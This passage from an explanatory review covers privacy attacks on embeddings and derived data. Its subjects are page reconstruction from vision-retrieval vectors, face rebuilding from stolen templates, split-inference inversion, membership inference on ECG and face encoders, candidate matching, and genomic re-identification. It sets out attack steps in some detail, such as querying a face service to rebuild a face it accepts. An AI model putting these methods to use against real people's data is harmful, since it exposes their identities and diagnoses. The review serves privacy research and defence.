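At PUMA's estimated speed, a 200-token answer would take almost four days. The rows can't be used to rank the systems fairly because the tests used different hardware and counted different parts of the work. Das and colleagues could directly compare the published results for only one of 1,891 pairs of systems.

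The systems also require different kinds of trust. PUMA's users must trust its three servers not to combine their shares, and SIGMA's must trust the dealer not to collude with either party. BumbleBee needs no outside party, because the user and the model's owner run the protocol between themselves. Most systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol, and many still reveal the length of the prompt. In return, users get mathematical protection that does not depend on the attacker's skill.

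### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware protects the prompt with a processor that encrypts part of its memory, called an enclave, so that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed report from the chip on the program inside the enclave. The device checks the signature against the chip maker's key and encrypts the prompt so that only that program can decrypt it. The user can then send the text itself without splitting the model.

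Recent data-centre graphics processors with a built-in confidential mode run large models at close to their normal speed. Cunningham groups enclaves with cryptographic methods and says they often slow a model down by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is too pessimistic for these processors. That figure fits older designs better, where the enclave sits in an ordinary processor and cannot use a graphics card safely. SecureInfer, which Cunningham describes, runs only the sensitive steps in the enclave and the rest on a graphics processor outside it, making it 3.7 times as fast as running everything in the enclave.

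Users of an enclave have to trust whoever wrote the program inside it and the chip maker, which designs the protection and holds the signing keys. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, in some cases by attaching equipment to the server's memory. The data centre's operator has that physical access, and may be the party the user wants to keep out.

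## Document pages and faces sent as image embeddings

A face-recognition system usually stores one vector per person, while some document search systems store about a thousand per scanned page. Both the number of vectors and their order affect what an attacker can recover. Researchers have reconstructed pages with legible text from ordered page vectors. They have also used single face vectors to generate faces that recognition systems accept as the right person, even when the picture differs a good deal from the original photograph.

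### How a page becomes a thousand vectors

Some newer document search systems work on the page image instead of extracting its text. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, divides the page into a grid of small squares called patches and computes one vector for each. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes one such system, ColPali, which uses a grid of 32 by 32 patches and so produces 1,024 vectors per page. To compare a query with a page, these systems use a rule that *Towards Storage-Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2025) gives as

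s(q, p) = Σⱼ maxᵢ (eᵢ · qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the vector of the query's j-th token and eᵢ is the vector of the page's i-th patch. For each query token, the system takes the score of the best-matching patch, then adds up these scores.

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, October 2026) tested whether someone who runs or breaks into a vector database could rebuild the document pages from their vectors. The main target was Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, an openly available encoder that produces a vector of 320 numbers for each patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The test pages averaged 1,241 vectors each, or about 397,000 numbers. The attacker has these vectors but no page images or file names, and does not know which encoder the company used. An attacker could be in this position if the company keeps the images in separate, better-protected storage, or if a backup of the database leaks.

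### Finding the encoder and the page shape

The attacker starts by identifying the encoder. Liu and colleagues used a pool of 13 public encoders and ruled out any that could not match the stolen vectors in length or number per page. This left fewer than three candidates on average. The attacker then runs each candidate on 2,000 public pages and picks the one whose vectors lie closest to the stolen ones. This method identified the correct encoder in all 26,000 tests, each using a single stolen page. Liu and colleagues did not try to invert pages from a private encoder.

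The attacker also needs to know the shape of the page. For example, 1,240 vectors could form 40 rows of 31 patches or 31 rows of 40. The attacker can usually work out the shape from the order of the vectors, because a patch tends to resemble the one directly below it. On a page 31 patches wide, that patch comes 31 places later in the list. The attacker tries each possible width, calculates the average similarity between vectors that far apart, and chooses the width with the highest average. This method found the right shape for 99.2% of pages.

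### Redrawing the page

To turn the vectors into a picture, Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on 682,818 public pages and their vectors. They used a method called flow matching, which mixes a compressed version of the page, x₀, with random noise, x₁:

xₜ = t x₀ + (1 − t) x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the page. The generator receives the mixture, t and the page's vectors, and learns to predict x₀ − x₁, the direction from the noise to the page. In an attack, it starts from noise and takes 50 small steps, each in the direction it predicts. A simpler network that produced the page in one step would average all the letters that fit the vectors, which would blur the text. Training took 23 hours on one data-centre GPU.

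The researchers tested the attack on 2,000 pages from a collection of 19,252, which includes financial filings, pharmaceutical documents and industrial manuals. They ran text-recognition software on each original and its reconstruction, then compared the text. The reconstructions contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the sensitive tokens, defined as numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. This definition covers names and amounts, but also the first word of many ordinary sentences.

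In one statistical table, the attack recovered 59 of 60 numbers exactly and changed a 58 to a 53. In a French company filing, it recovered one registration number but added a digit to another and got a letter of the company's name wrong. The researchers chose these examples by hand. Across all pages, about half the words in the reconstructions did not match the originals, and an attacker could not tell which ones. Liu and colleagues suggested generating several versions of a page and keeping what they share, but did not test this.

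Without the vectors, the generator recovered only 0.1% of the words, so it was not guessing the 47% from its training. But pages of the same kind share a lot of vocabulary, so returning the public page with the most similar vectors gave 23% of the words and 15% of the sensitive tokens.

The researchers also tested whether each reconstruction could identify its source page. They embedded the reconstruction and used it to search all 19,252 pages, and the source came first 98.4% of the time. With a different encoder, the figure was 97.7%, so the result does not depend on quirks of the encoder under attack. Even when the software could read fewer than a tenth of a page's words, the source came first in 75% of cases. This test only measures the quality of the reconstruction, because an attacker who already has a document can search for its vectors directly.

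### Pooling and shuffling

Liu and colleagues tested two defences that add little overhead. Token pooling, which companies already use to save storage, averages similar patch vectors together. Shuffling stores each page's vectors in random order. This doesn't change search results, because the scoring rule takes the best match wherever it is in the list.

| Stored vectors | Vectors per page | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first |
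|---|---|---|---|---|
| In original order | 1,241 | 47% | 45% | 98.4% |
| Pooled by a factor of 3 | 413 | 8% | 4% | 1.1% |
| Pooled by a factor of 9 | 137 | 8% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 1,241 | 8% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order by the attacker | 1,241 | 23% | 21% | 93.5% |
| For comparison: most similar public page | | 23% | 15% | 19.9% |

Both defences cut word recovery to about 8%, but an attacker can partly undo the shuffle. The encoder computes each vector in the context of the whole page, so the vector keeps traces of its patch's position. The researchers trained a small model to predict each vector's row and column, which took 57 minutes. Training examples are easy to make, because an attacker can encode public pages and knows where every patch belongs. A standard matching algorithm then assigned each vector to a different place in the grid.

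The predicted positions were off by 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns on average, compared with 12.6 and 11.3 for a random order. That was accurate enough to raise the share of source pages ranked first from 3.8% to 93.5%. The remaining errors damaged the text more, and whole lines often appeared at the wrong height. The attack recovered no more words than the most similar public page contained, though it recovered more of the sensitive tokens. Shuffling therefore still hid much of the text from this attack, but the page remained recognisable.

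Pooling resisted inversion better. A merged vector may average patches from several parts of the page, so it has no single position to restore. Pooling by a factor of 9 kept 97.8% of the search quality on average, though quality fell 5.2% on French financial filings. Liu and colleagues call inverting pooled vectors an open problem and warn that their own failure to do it is not evidence of safety. Pooled vectors still leaked some information, since with a factor of 3 the source page typically ranked 496th of 19,252, while chance would put it near the middle.

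The attack worked less well on a second encoder, ColQwen3.5-4.5B, which uses a lower image resolution and about 740 vectors per page. The source page still came first 70.2% of the time, but the reconstructions contained only 8% of the words, well below the 22% from the most similar public page. Restoring a shuffled order raised first-place matches only from 0.6% to 11.2%. The researchers had trained this version of the attack on fewer pages, but that doesn't explain the difference, because with a similarly small training set they recovered 55.5% of the words from the first encoder, more than in the main experiment. They could not say whether the second encoder leaked less because of its resolution, its number of vectors or something else.

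### One vector per face

When a person enrols, a face-recognition system computes a vector, called a face template, from their photograph. At a later check, it computes another template from a new image and accepts the person if the two templates are similar enough. *DiffMI* (2025) reports that operators often regard templates as anonymised and store them unencrypted.

The similarity threshold determines the false-match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. At a rate of 0.1%, one stranger in a thousand would be accepted. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the false-match rate.

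In 2018, Mai, Cao, Yuen and Jain published an early attack, which used a neural network to turn templates directly into small images. According to Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, its faces passed 95.2% of the time at a false-match rate of 0.1%. They were blurry, though, and later attacks use an image generator that can already draw realistic faces. The attacker trains only a small network that converts a template into the generator's input:

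1. The attacker takes a public photograph and obtains its template t from the recogniser.
2. The small network converts t into a code, and the generator draws a face from it.
3. A recogniser computes the new face's template t̂, and training adjusts the small network to bring t̂ closer to t.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, measure the gap between the templates as

L = (1/d) Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̂ᵢ)² + 1 − cos(t, t̂)

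where d is the number of values in a template. Other terms reward the network for matching the original's colours and features such as age or hair. Once training is finished, the attacker only has to feed in a stolen template.

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) presented one of the strongest peer-reviewed attacks of this kind in *CLIP-FTI*. Their network predicts a description of the eyes, nose and mouth from the template, then uses the description and the template to control the generator. They tested it on LFW, a standard collection of face photographs, using templates from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace matched 99.4% of the rebuilt faces to the original photograph and 81.7% to a different photograph of the same person. The best earlier method reached 95.0% and 46.6%. The improvement almost disappeared on templates from another recogniser, ElasticFace,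 where rebuilt faces from both methods matched the original photograph about 94% to 95% of the time.

A face rebuilt from one system's template can also fool another system, but less reliably. At the same false-match rate, the recogniser HRNet accepted 65% of faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates, and GhostNet accepted 28%.

In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, also peer-reviewed, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) took an approach similar to ALGEN's. They trained a three-layer network to translate stolen templates into those of another recogniser, which an existing image generator accepts as input. At a false-match rate of 1%, four other recognisers accepted between 66% and 99% of the reconstructed faces, with an average of 84%. Without the translation, the average was 7.5%. These rates are not comparable with those of Dai and colleagues, because the threshold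 was ten times more permissive and the photographs were different.

Neither study used settings as strict as those of some high-security systems. Kim, Paik and colleagues point out that NIST's benchmark uses a false-match rate of one in a million. They also show that an attacker may not need a stolen template. Their attack submits 100 face images to a system and records the similarity score between each image and the enrolled person. Each score gives an approximate equation for the hidden template, and combining the equations produces an estimate good enough to rebuild a face. Amazon Rekognition accepted 92.8% of these faces at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. On open-source recognisers at a false-match rate of one in a million, the attack's success rate ranged from 33% to 89%.

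An attack trained on one recogniser's templates can fail on those of others. Shen and colleagues trained CLIP-FTI on ArcFace templates and tested it on templates from ten other recognisers. At a false-match rate of 1%, the faces it produced passed about 1% of the time, the same as a stranger's. Their own attack, trained on templates from five recognisers, produced faces that passed 35% to 47% of the time on six others. They attribute this to similarities in how recognisers arrange their templates. The result is surprising because, as with text encoders, two recognisers can arrange templates similarly and still represent the same face with different numbers. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know which recogniser produced a template.

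### Why a rebuilt face need not match the photograph

Recognisers learn to ignore lighting, pose and hairstyle, which means many different pictures produce nearly the same template. The attacker needs only one picture whose template falls within the matching threshold. The faces Dai and colleagues reconstructed scored 0.25 on a measure of structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, but ArcFace accepted 99.4% of them.

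A reconstructed face can also resemble the photograph without the recogniser accepting it as a match. Shen and colleagues gave CLIP-FTI templates from FaceNet, a recogniser it had not trained on. The eyes, noses and mouths it drew were closer to the originals pixel by pixel than those from Shen's own attack, but FaceNet accepted 1% of CLIP-FTI's faces and 99.7% of those from Shen's attack. Perhaps CLIP-FTI drew average faces, which are fairly close to everyone's in pixels but lack the features FaceNet needs to match them to a particular person.

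A reconstructed face might match the person on one recogniser by exploiting that recogniser's quirks, without looking much like them. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) therefore counts a reconstruction as successful only if a separate recogniser matches it to the original. This better tests whether the stolen template reveals someone's appearance, but an attacker who only wants to log in just needs a match on the original system.

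### Template protection

Template protection transforms a template before storing it, usually with random parameters chosen for each user. The system then compares templates in their transformed form. If someone steals the database, the operator can issue new templates with new parameters, which matters because people can't change their faces.

Han and colleagues trained their attack on templates protected in three ways. PolyProtect passes the template's numbers through polynomials with parameters specific to each user. MLP-Hash passes them through a randomly weighted network and rounds the output to bits, and SlerpFace rotates the template towards random noise. The table shows how often four recognisers accepted the rebuilt faces at a false-match rate of 1%.

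| Protection | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 67% | 77% |
| PolyProtect | 50% | 7% | 6% | 15% |
| MLP-Hash, same seed for everyone | 82% | 55% | 57% | 72% |
| SlerpFace | 79% | 9% | 8% | 15% |

PolyProtect and SlerpFace cut the attack's success sharply for three of the recognisers but left it high for MobileFace. MLP-Hash did worst, but Han and colleagues tested it with the same random seed for every user. Its main safeguard is giving each user a different seed, so the result doesn't show how well MLP-Hash works as designed.

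Splitting a template between servers also protected it only partly. Given less than 30% of the template's numbers, with zeros in place of the rest, Han and colleagues' attack still succeeded 32.5% of the time at a false-match rate of 1%.

Fuzzy extractors are a cryptographic alternative to storing a face template. They derive a stable secret from slightly different readings of the same face, but not every such scheme hides the face. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes an attack on one scheme, Facial-FE, and its variants. The attack computes a substitute template from the stored values, and an image generator turns it into a face that can pass as the enrolled person.

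*From Measurement to Mitigation* proposes a defence for image search systems that do not need to recognise people. The defence averages the vectors of each person's photographs, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and removes some of those directions from every vector. A face-recognition system can't use this defence because it needs the information that the method removes.

### Photographs sent to split vision-language models

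Split inference sends far more numbers per image than either of these systems stores. The user's device runs the image encoder, converts its output into the language model's format, runs the language model's first layers, and sends the resulting vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 2.4 million numbers in total. This is seven times the number of colour values in the picture. The vectors arrive in a fixed order, one per image patch.

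*Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) described an attack called RASR that recovers both the image and the accompanying text. Like ActInv, it requires the weights of the client's layers. The attacker trains a network on public images to reverse the client's processing stage by stage, from hidden states to image features and then to pixels. RASR then runs the rebuilt image through the client's layers and adjusts it over 100 rounds to bring its hidden states closer to those the server received.

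The researchers split two models about two-thirds of the way through, so the client ran 23 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B or 20 of LLaVA. Reconstructions of celebrity photographs sent through Qwen3-VL had a mean squared error of 0.013, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The typical error was therefore about 12% of the brightness range, compared with 17% for the best earlier attack. The reconstructions kept the layout, colours and general appearance of the pictures.

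RASR recovered 95.7% of the texts exactly across three collections and both models, compared with about 80% for the SipIt attack. It took less than 0.3 seconds per token, whereas SipIt took one to three minutes. Running more layers on the client gave little protection. Even at the last layer of Qwen3-VL, RASR recovered 91% of the tokens, and the image error grew only gradually with depth.

A classifier for ten attributes, such as glasses, a smile or a beard, was right 87% of the time on the faces rebuilt from Qwen3-VL and 94% on the originals. The 87% overstates the leak because some attributes are rare, so always answering "no moustache", for example, would usually be right. A fairer measure gives equal weight to people with and without each attribute. By that measure, predicting the attributes directly from the hidden states was 77% to 82% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

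The injectivity theorem from the previous section does not cover images, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Jin and colleagues therefore proved a narrower result. Let J_c describe how the hidden states respond to small changes in a meaningful feature, such as a smile, and J_u how they respond to irrelevant changes, such as brightness. An attacker can in principle recover the meaningful features near a given image if

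σ_min((I − J_u J_u†) J_c) > 0

together with some smoothness conditions. The expression in the outer brackets removes any response that an irrelevant change could imitate, and σ_min measures the weakest response that remains. The value was positive in all 2,800 of the researchers' measurements, which covered 100 images, two models, seven layers of each and two sets of features. This supports the theorem's relevance for the features they tested, but does not show that an attacker can recover every detail of an image.

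Fine detail seems harder to recover. On Qwen3-VL, the 100 rounds of adjustment reduced the mismatch in hidden states by 61% but barely sharpened the edges in the picture. Jin and colleagues think many images with different fine details produce almost the same hidden states. They did not test whether an attacker could read small print in a photographed document or whether a face recogniser would match the rebuilt faces to the right people. They also did not test any defences.

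## Heart recordings and the question of who is in a dataset

An attacker can sometimes learn something sensitive just from knowing that a person has a record in a dataset, without reconstructing the record. The heart recordings in CHFDB, a public dataset, all come from patients with congestive heart failure, so anyone who finds out that a person is in it learns their diagnosis.

Researchers use the term membership inference for two different problems. Training membership means that the developers of an encoder used a person's record to train it. Database membership means that a company stores or sends a vector computed from the person's record. If a hospital downloads a finished encoder and runs it on the records of today's patients, those patients are in its database but not in the training data. An encoder that reveals nothing about its training data can therefore still expose everyone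 whose records pass through it later.

### How training can mark its own data

An encoder reveals whether a record was in its training data if its outputs for training records differ from its outputs for new ones. Where that difference is likely to appear depends on the training method.

Contrastive training takes a record, makes two slightly altered copies, and teaches the encoder to give them nearly the same vector. For a heart recording, the alterations might be a small change in amplitude or timing. The loss to minimise is

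L = −log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(z, z′)/τ) ]

Here z and z⁺ are the vectors of the two copies, z′ runs over every vector in the batch except z, and τ is a small constant. The loss falls as the two copies' vectors move closer together and the other vectors move away from them. Training repeats this many times, using only the training records. If the encoder fits those records better than it fits heart recordings in general, altered copies of a training record will end up closer together than altered copies of a new one.

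The same loss pushes different training records apart. It gives no direct reason for one patient's vector to sit close to another's.

Masked reconstruction hides part of each record, often half, and trains the encoder and a decoder together to fill it in. Any sign that a record was used in training is more likely to appear as an unusually small reconstruction error than in the distances between vectors.

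### The test on heart recordings

In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders on each of five public collections of electrocardiograms (ECGs). Two, SimCLR and TS2Vec, are contrastive. The other two are masked autoencoders, one convolutional and one a transformer.

The researchers tested attackers with different levels of access. One receives only a score for each ten-second stretch of a recording, such as the reconstruction error, which a service might return as a quality check. Another receives the embeddings, as a research partner might. Both need a recording of the person in question. The attacker with embeddings also needs recordings from some people known to be in the training set, which a hospital that contributed part of the data would have.

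The embedding attack works in three steps:

1. The attacker embeds many stretches of the person's recording and averages the vectors into one vector, z.
2. The attacker measures the distance from z to the five nearest vectors of known members. The score is the average of these distances with a minus sign, so a higher score means closer.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training set. The researchers set the threshold on separate people so that about 1% of non-members would pass.

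The table gives two results for each encoder. The AUC is the share of all possible pairs of a member and a non-member in which the member scores higher, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The percentage is the true positive rate, the share of members that the attack identifies at the 1% threshold.

| Collection | SimCLR (contrastive) | TS2Vec (contrastive) | Masked, convolutional | Masked, transformer |
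|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB, wearable recordings | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 100% | 0.75 / 57% | 0.61 / 29% |
| CHFDB, heart failure | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 100% | 0.71 / 43% | 0.55 / 14% |
| LTDB, day-long recordings | 0.75 / 67% | 0.68 / 33% | 0.52 / 0% | 0.51 / 0% |
| MITDB, irregular heartbeats | 0.68 / 35% | 0.66 / 30% | 0.55 / 17% | 0.54 / 13% |
| SHAREE, high blood pressure | 0.69 / 26% | 0.68 / 28% | 0.58 / 15% | 0.52 / 6% |

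The study also reports an "advantage", the measure Song and Raghunathan used for membership. In its tables this is the true positive rate minus the 1% target, so it adds no information beyond that rate.

The result of an attack with an AUC near 0.7 is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people took part in a study like SHAREE. An attack that flags 28% of participants and 1% of everyone else would flag 28 participants and 99 people who did not take part.

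Whether embeddings or scores leaked more depended on the training method. Embeddings gave a higher AUC than scores in all ten comparisons with contrastive encoders, but a lower one in eight of ten with masked encoders. The convolutional masked encoder trained on BUTQDB is the clearest case, since its reconstruction error alone gave an AUC of 0.94 and its embeddings gave 0.75. A service that returns only a quality score may therefore leak more than one that returns embeddings, if the encoder learned by filling in gaps.

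### Why the perfect scores need caution

The perfect scores come from tests on very few people. On BUTQDB and CHFDB, the masked encoders' true positive rates are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the test included about seven members. Identifying all seven is compatible with an underlying rate as low as 65%. With a similar number of non-members, the test can't measure a 1% false positive rate, because a single false positive would make the rate 14%.

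Cohort size cannot fully explain the differences in leakage. Wang and colleagues conclude that small cohorts leak most, and describe BUTQDB and CHFDB as the smallest. But the number and length of the recordings imply that LTDB has only six or seven people, about half as many as CHFDB, and it leaked much less.

The larger problem is that the non-members came from other collections, which used different devices, because each encoder had trained on nearly everyone in its own collection. BUTQDB recorded 1,000 measurements per second and SHAREE 128, and the researchers converted everything to 250, which can leave traces that a neural network picks up. The known members in the attacker's reference set all come from one collection, so the attack may detect that a recording came from the same equipment, whether or not the encoder trained on it. The attack might also appear to succeed against an encoder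 trained on entirely different recordings, but the study did not test this.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this confusion and argue that tracing a recording to a hospital is itself a privacy risk. That is true if the attacker finds an unlabelled recording. However, an attacker who wants to know whether a neighbour took part in a heart study would more likely have a new recording, for instance from a smartwatch, which would not carry the marks of the hospital's equipment.

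### Faces: the same test with a fairer comparison

In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) measured how much difference the choice of non-members makes in face recognition. They trained 180 recognisers on subsets of WebFace4M, a collection of about 4 million photographs of 206,000 people, and kept some people in the collection out of training to use as non-members.

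Face recognisers give a stronger reason to expect a leak than the ECG encoders do. Their training explicitly pulls all photographs of one person together and pushes different people apart. People in the training set should therefore form tighter clusters than strangers do. The simplest measure of tightness is the average similarity between all pairs of a person's k photographs:

s̄ = (2 / (k(k − 1))) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

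Here e₁ to e_k are the vectors of the photographs. The attacker needs at least two photographs and the recogniser's embeddings, but not its weights. Öztürk and Marcel tested this measure and three related ones, two of which also require some of the training settings. They then trained a small classifier on all four. The table shows the range of AUCs across nine combinations of network and training loss.

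| People in the training set | Best single measure | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The number of people in the training data affected the leak far more than the network's size or the exact loss. Longer training also increased the leak. The recognisers that leaked most were nearly useless. On a benchmark balanced across four ethnic groups, those trained on 1,000 people had an error rate of about 34%, against about 3% for those trained on 100,000. The leak from a working commercial recogniser is more likely to be near the bottom of the table, or below it. The researchers could not measure the leak from recognisers trained on the whole collection, because nobody was left to serve as a non-member.

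The researchers also measured how much the result changes when non-members come from a different source. People photographed partly in profile form looser clusters than people photographed only from the front, so they look like non-members even if the recogniser was trained on neither group. Starting from an AUC of 0.71, which they took as typical with 100,000 people in training, this difference in pose alone would add 0.26 and blurrier photographs would add 0.22, compared with the 0.21 above guessing that came from training itself.

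The ECG leak may still be real. Encoders trained on a dozen patients resemble the 1,000-person recognisers more than the 100,000-person ones, and the 1,000-person recognisers leaked even under the fair comparison. But the ECG study cannot separate the two effects, so its perfect scores are an upper estimate of what the encoders retain about individuals.

### Weak and null results

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, tested three successive versions of MoCo, a contrastive method for images. They trained each encoder for 2,000 passes on 20,000 small pictures and gave the attacker 2,000 pictures known to be in the training set to learn from. The pictures outside the training set came from the same collections. Against the first version, all four attacks were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Against the third, the best attacks were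 right 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection.

One of those attacks, which the researchers devised themselves, uses only the length of the vector. On a network trained with the second version of MoCo, new images got longer vectors on average than training images. The attacker estimates the typical length and spread for each group and assigns an image to the more likely group. Many embedding services rescale every vector to length 1, which would remove this signal but not the others.

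Even 98% accuracy can overstate what an attacker learns about an individual. The attacks sorted most images correctly, but when Sun and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, no attack on the third version caught more than 6% of the members. An attacker could therefore rarely be sure about any one image.

Sun and colleagues conclude that better encoders leak more, but their results on the encoders that MoCo's developers released support this less clearly. The length attack was right 68% to 78% of the time on the second version and 54% to 67% on the third, depending on how they measured length. The developers had trained the second version for 800 passes and the third for 300, so the amount of training may matter as much as the method. For the second version, the researchers also took members from ImageNet and non-members from a different collection of much smaller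 pictures, which could cause the same confusion as in the ECG study.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* found even less leakage. This 2025 study took a model trained on electronic health records and tested it on 10,000 patient histories from its training and test groups. Histories from the training group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the attacker supplied 1,024 tokens of each patient's history. The text encoders that Song and Raghunathan tested in 2020 also revealed little about training membership.

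### Looking for a known record among stored vectors

Database membership is often much easier to establish, because it does not depend on any flaw in the encoder's training. In an attack called candidate matching, the attacker lists records that might be in the database, embeds each one with the same encoder, and looks for the result among the stored vectors.

Suppose a clinic stores one vector for each line of its patient list, and every line has the form "Anna Keller, diagnosis: asthma". An attacker copies the vectors but not the text. They know that Anna Keller is a patient and want to learn her diagnosis. They write a line with her name for each of 200 common diagnoses and embed them all. At about 12 tokens per line, the 2,400 tokens would have cost about a fortieth of a cent at OpenAI's 2023 price.

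The attacker then compares each of the 200 vectors with every vector in the database. Most will have fairly close neighbours, perhaps with a similarity of 0.9, because the database contains other diagnoses and other people with similar names. If the line "Anna Keller, diagnosis: bipolar disorder" has a neighbour with a similarity of 1.000, the attacker has found her record. A laptop can make the 200 million comparisons needed for a database of a million lines in about a minute.

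This attack needs no decoder, and it works even if the vector is impossible to invert, as long as the encoder gives the same text the same vector every time. Inversion must find one sentence among all possible sentences, and when Elaasar and Lopes used it on short health-related requests, it recovered at most 47% of them word for word. Candidate matching only has to choose among 200 texts. It recognises any text on the list, however odd the wording, and misses any text that isn't on it.

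The attack gets harder as the record gets less predictable. A simple list of candidate records would fail for free-text notes, because nobody can guess a doctor's exact words. The closest candidate may still point to the right diagnosis, but one candidate is always closest, even if Anna Keller was never a patient, so only a near-perfect match shows that she was.

The attacker also needs black-box access to the same encoder, and the attack by Raelijohn and colleagues shows that keeping the encoder's name secret may not prevent this access. A private encoder that only the clinic can query would block the simple version of the attack.

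Images and recordings can be matched in the same way, though never exactly. Someone with a photograph of a person can embed it and look for the nearest face template without reconstructing a face. Heart and pulse recordings also contain stable personal features. Wang, of the ECG study, said in Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets* that linkage attacks succeeded about as often on pulse recordings from a smartphone dataset as on ECGs.

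### The comparison with hashed phone numbers

Companies have made a similar mistake with hashes of email addresses and phone numbers. The same address or number always produces the same hash. In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, warned companies not to claim that hashing personal information makes it anonymous.

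Hashed phone numbers are easy to recover because there are few possible inputs. A ten-digit phone number has at most 10 billion possible values, so an attacker who computes a billion hashes per second can try them all in ten seconds and look up any hash in the results. According to the FTC, its former chief technologist, Ed Felten, said in 2012 that guessing would recover a hashed Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a coffee, and by 2024 it took seconds.

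An attacker with a list of likely inputs only needs to try those. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook already has its users' addresses and can hash them to find matches. According to the FTC, Facebook learned which of its users were seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements.

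The FTC's statement does not mention embeddings, but candidate matching is the same guess-and-check attack. In one respect embeddings are worse, because an attacker can work out a record one part at a time. If the clinic's lines also contained one of 365 dates and one of 100 doctors' names, a hash would force the attacker to try up to

200 × 365 × 100 = 7,300,000

combinations. With embeddings, a line with the right diagnosis and the wrong date will usually be closer to the target than one with both wrong. Having found the vectors closest to Anna Keller's name, an attacker could try the diagnoses, then the dates, then the doctors, which takes about 200 + 365 + 100 = 665 guesses. The order may need some repetition, because the parts of a sentence affect one another's vectors. But even all 7.3 million combinations would have cost only about $15 to embed in 2023, at 20 tokens each.

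Hashes and embeddings also let someone link records without guessing their contents. In its 2015 complaint against Nomi, which tracked shoppers through their phones, the FTC pointed out that a hashed device number still identifies the same device every time it appears. Two databases that use the same encoder will hold identical vectors for identical texts, so someone with both can match those entries.

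### Matching gene activity to genomes

Candidate matching can work even when the released data are a noisy by-product of the identifying information. The best evidence for this comes from genetics and concerns measurements of gene activity, not embeddings.

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Researchers often share the resulting tables openly because they contain no DNA sequence. But some inherited variants make particular genes more or less active, and geneticists have published long lists of these associations. Someone with these lists can use a person's gene activity to guess which variants they have.

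*Privacy of single-cell gene expression data* (Cho, 2024) describes how Walker and colleagues used this in a study in the journal *Cell*. They summed the counts from all of a person's cells of one type, guessed the person's variants from the total, and compared the guesses with each genome in a set of candidates. The data came from blood samples of 979 people in one collection and 258 in another, and covered 14 types of immune cell.

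The guesses were poor, with no method getting more than 62% of the variants right. Yet using publicly available associations, the attack matched over 80% of people to the correct genome. A match counted if the correct genome ranked first for at least one of the 14 cell types, which is generous because a real attacker wouldn't know which cell type's result was correct. With only one cell type, the attack still matched over 70%.

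A hypothetical calculation shows how guesses that are often wrong can still identify a person if there are enough of them. Suppose the guesses agree with the right person's genome at 60% of locations and with a stranger's at 50%. Over 100 independent locations, the right person scores about 60 and a stranger about 50, give or take 5. Two or three strangers in every hundred would reach 60 by chance, so a set of 979 candidates would contain more than 20 false matches. Over 1,000 locations, the scores are about 600 and 500, give or take 16, and practically no stranger would come close to 600.

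Earlier work on bulk data, which average gene activity over many cells, shows that a person can be identified even among thousands of candidates. *Assessing transcriptomic reidentification risks using discriminative sequence models* (Sadhuka, Fridman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method trained on 588 people in the United States and tested on 292 Finns. Using only four of the 23 pairs of chromosomes, the method picked the right genome from 22,288 candidates for 273 of the Finns. The paper also considers an attacker who doesn't know whether the person is among the candidates. Such an attacker has to set a minimum score and claim no match below it.

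A derived record can be too inaccurate to reveal the original data and still accurate enough to match to a person. Showing that reconstructions from an embedding are full of errors therefore doesn't show that the embedding can't be matched to someone. These studies don't show that the genetic signal would survive a further step, such as an encoder that summarises each cell or a two-dimensional plot of the cells.

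The attacker also needs genomes to match against. GenomeWeb's *Participant Health Privacy at Risk From Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Data, Study Suggests* (2024) quotes the researchers' caveat that, because accuracy is low, an attacker without an outside database may be unable to work out a person's full genome from the counts alone. With such a database, an attacker could link a named genome to whatever the study recorded about that person, such as whether they have lupus.

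## Published scatter plots of people's records

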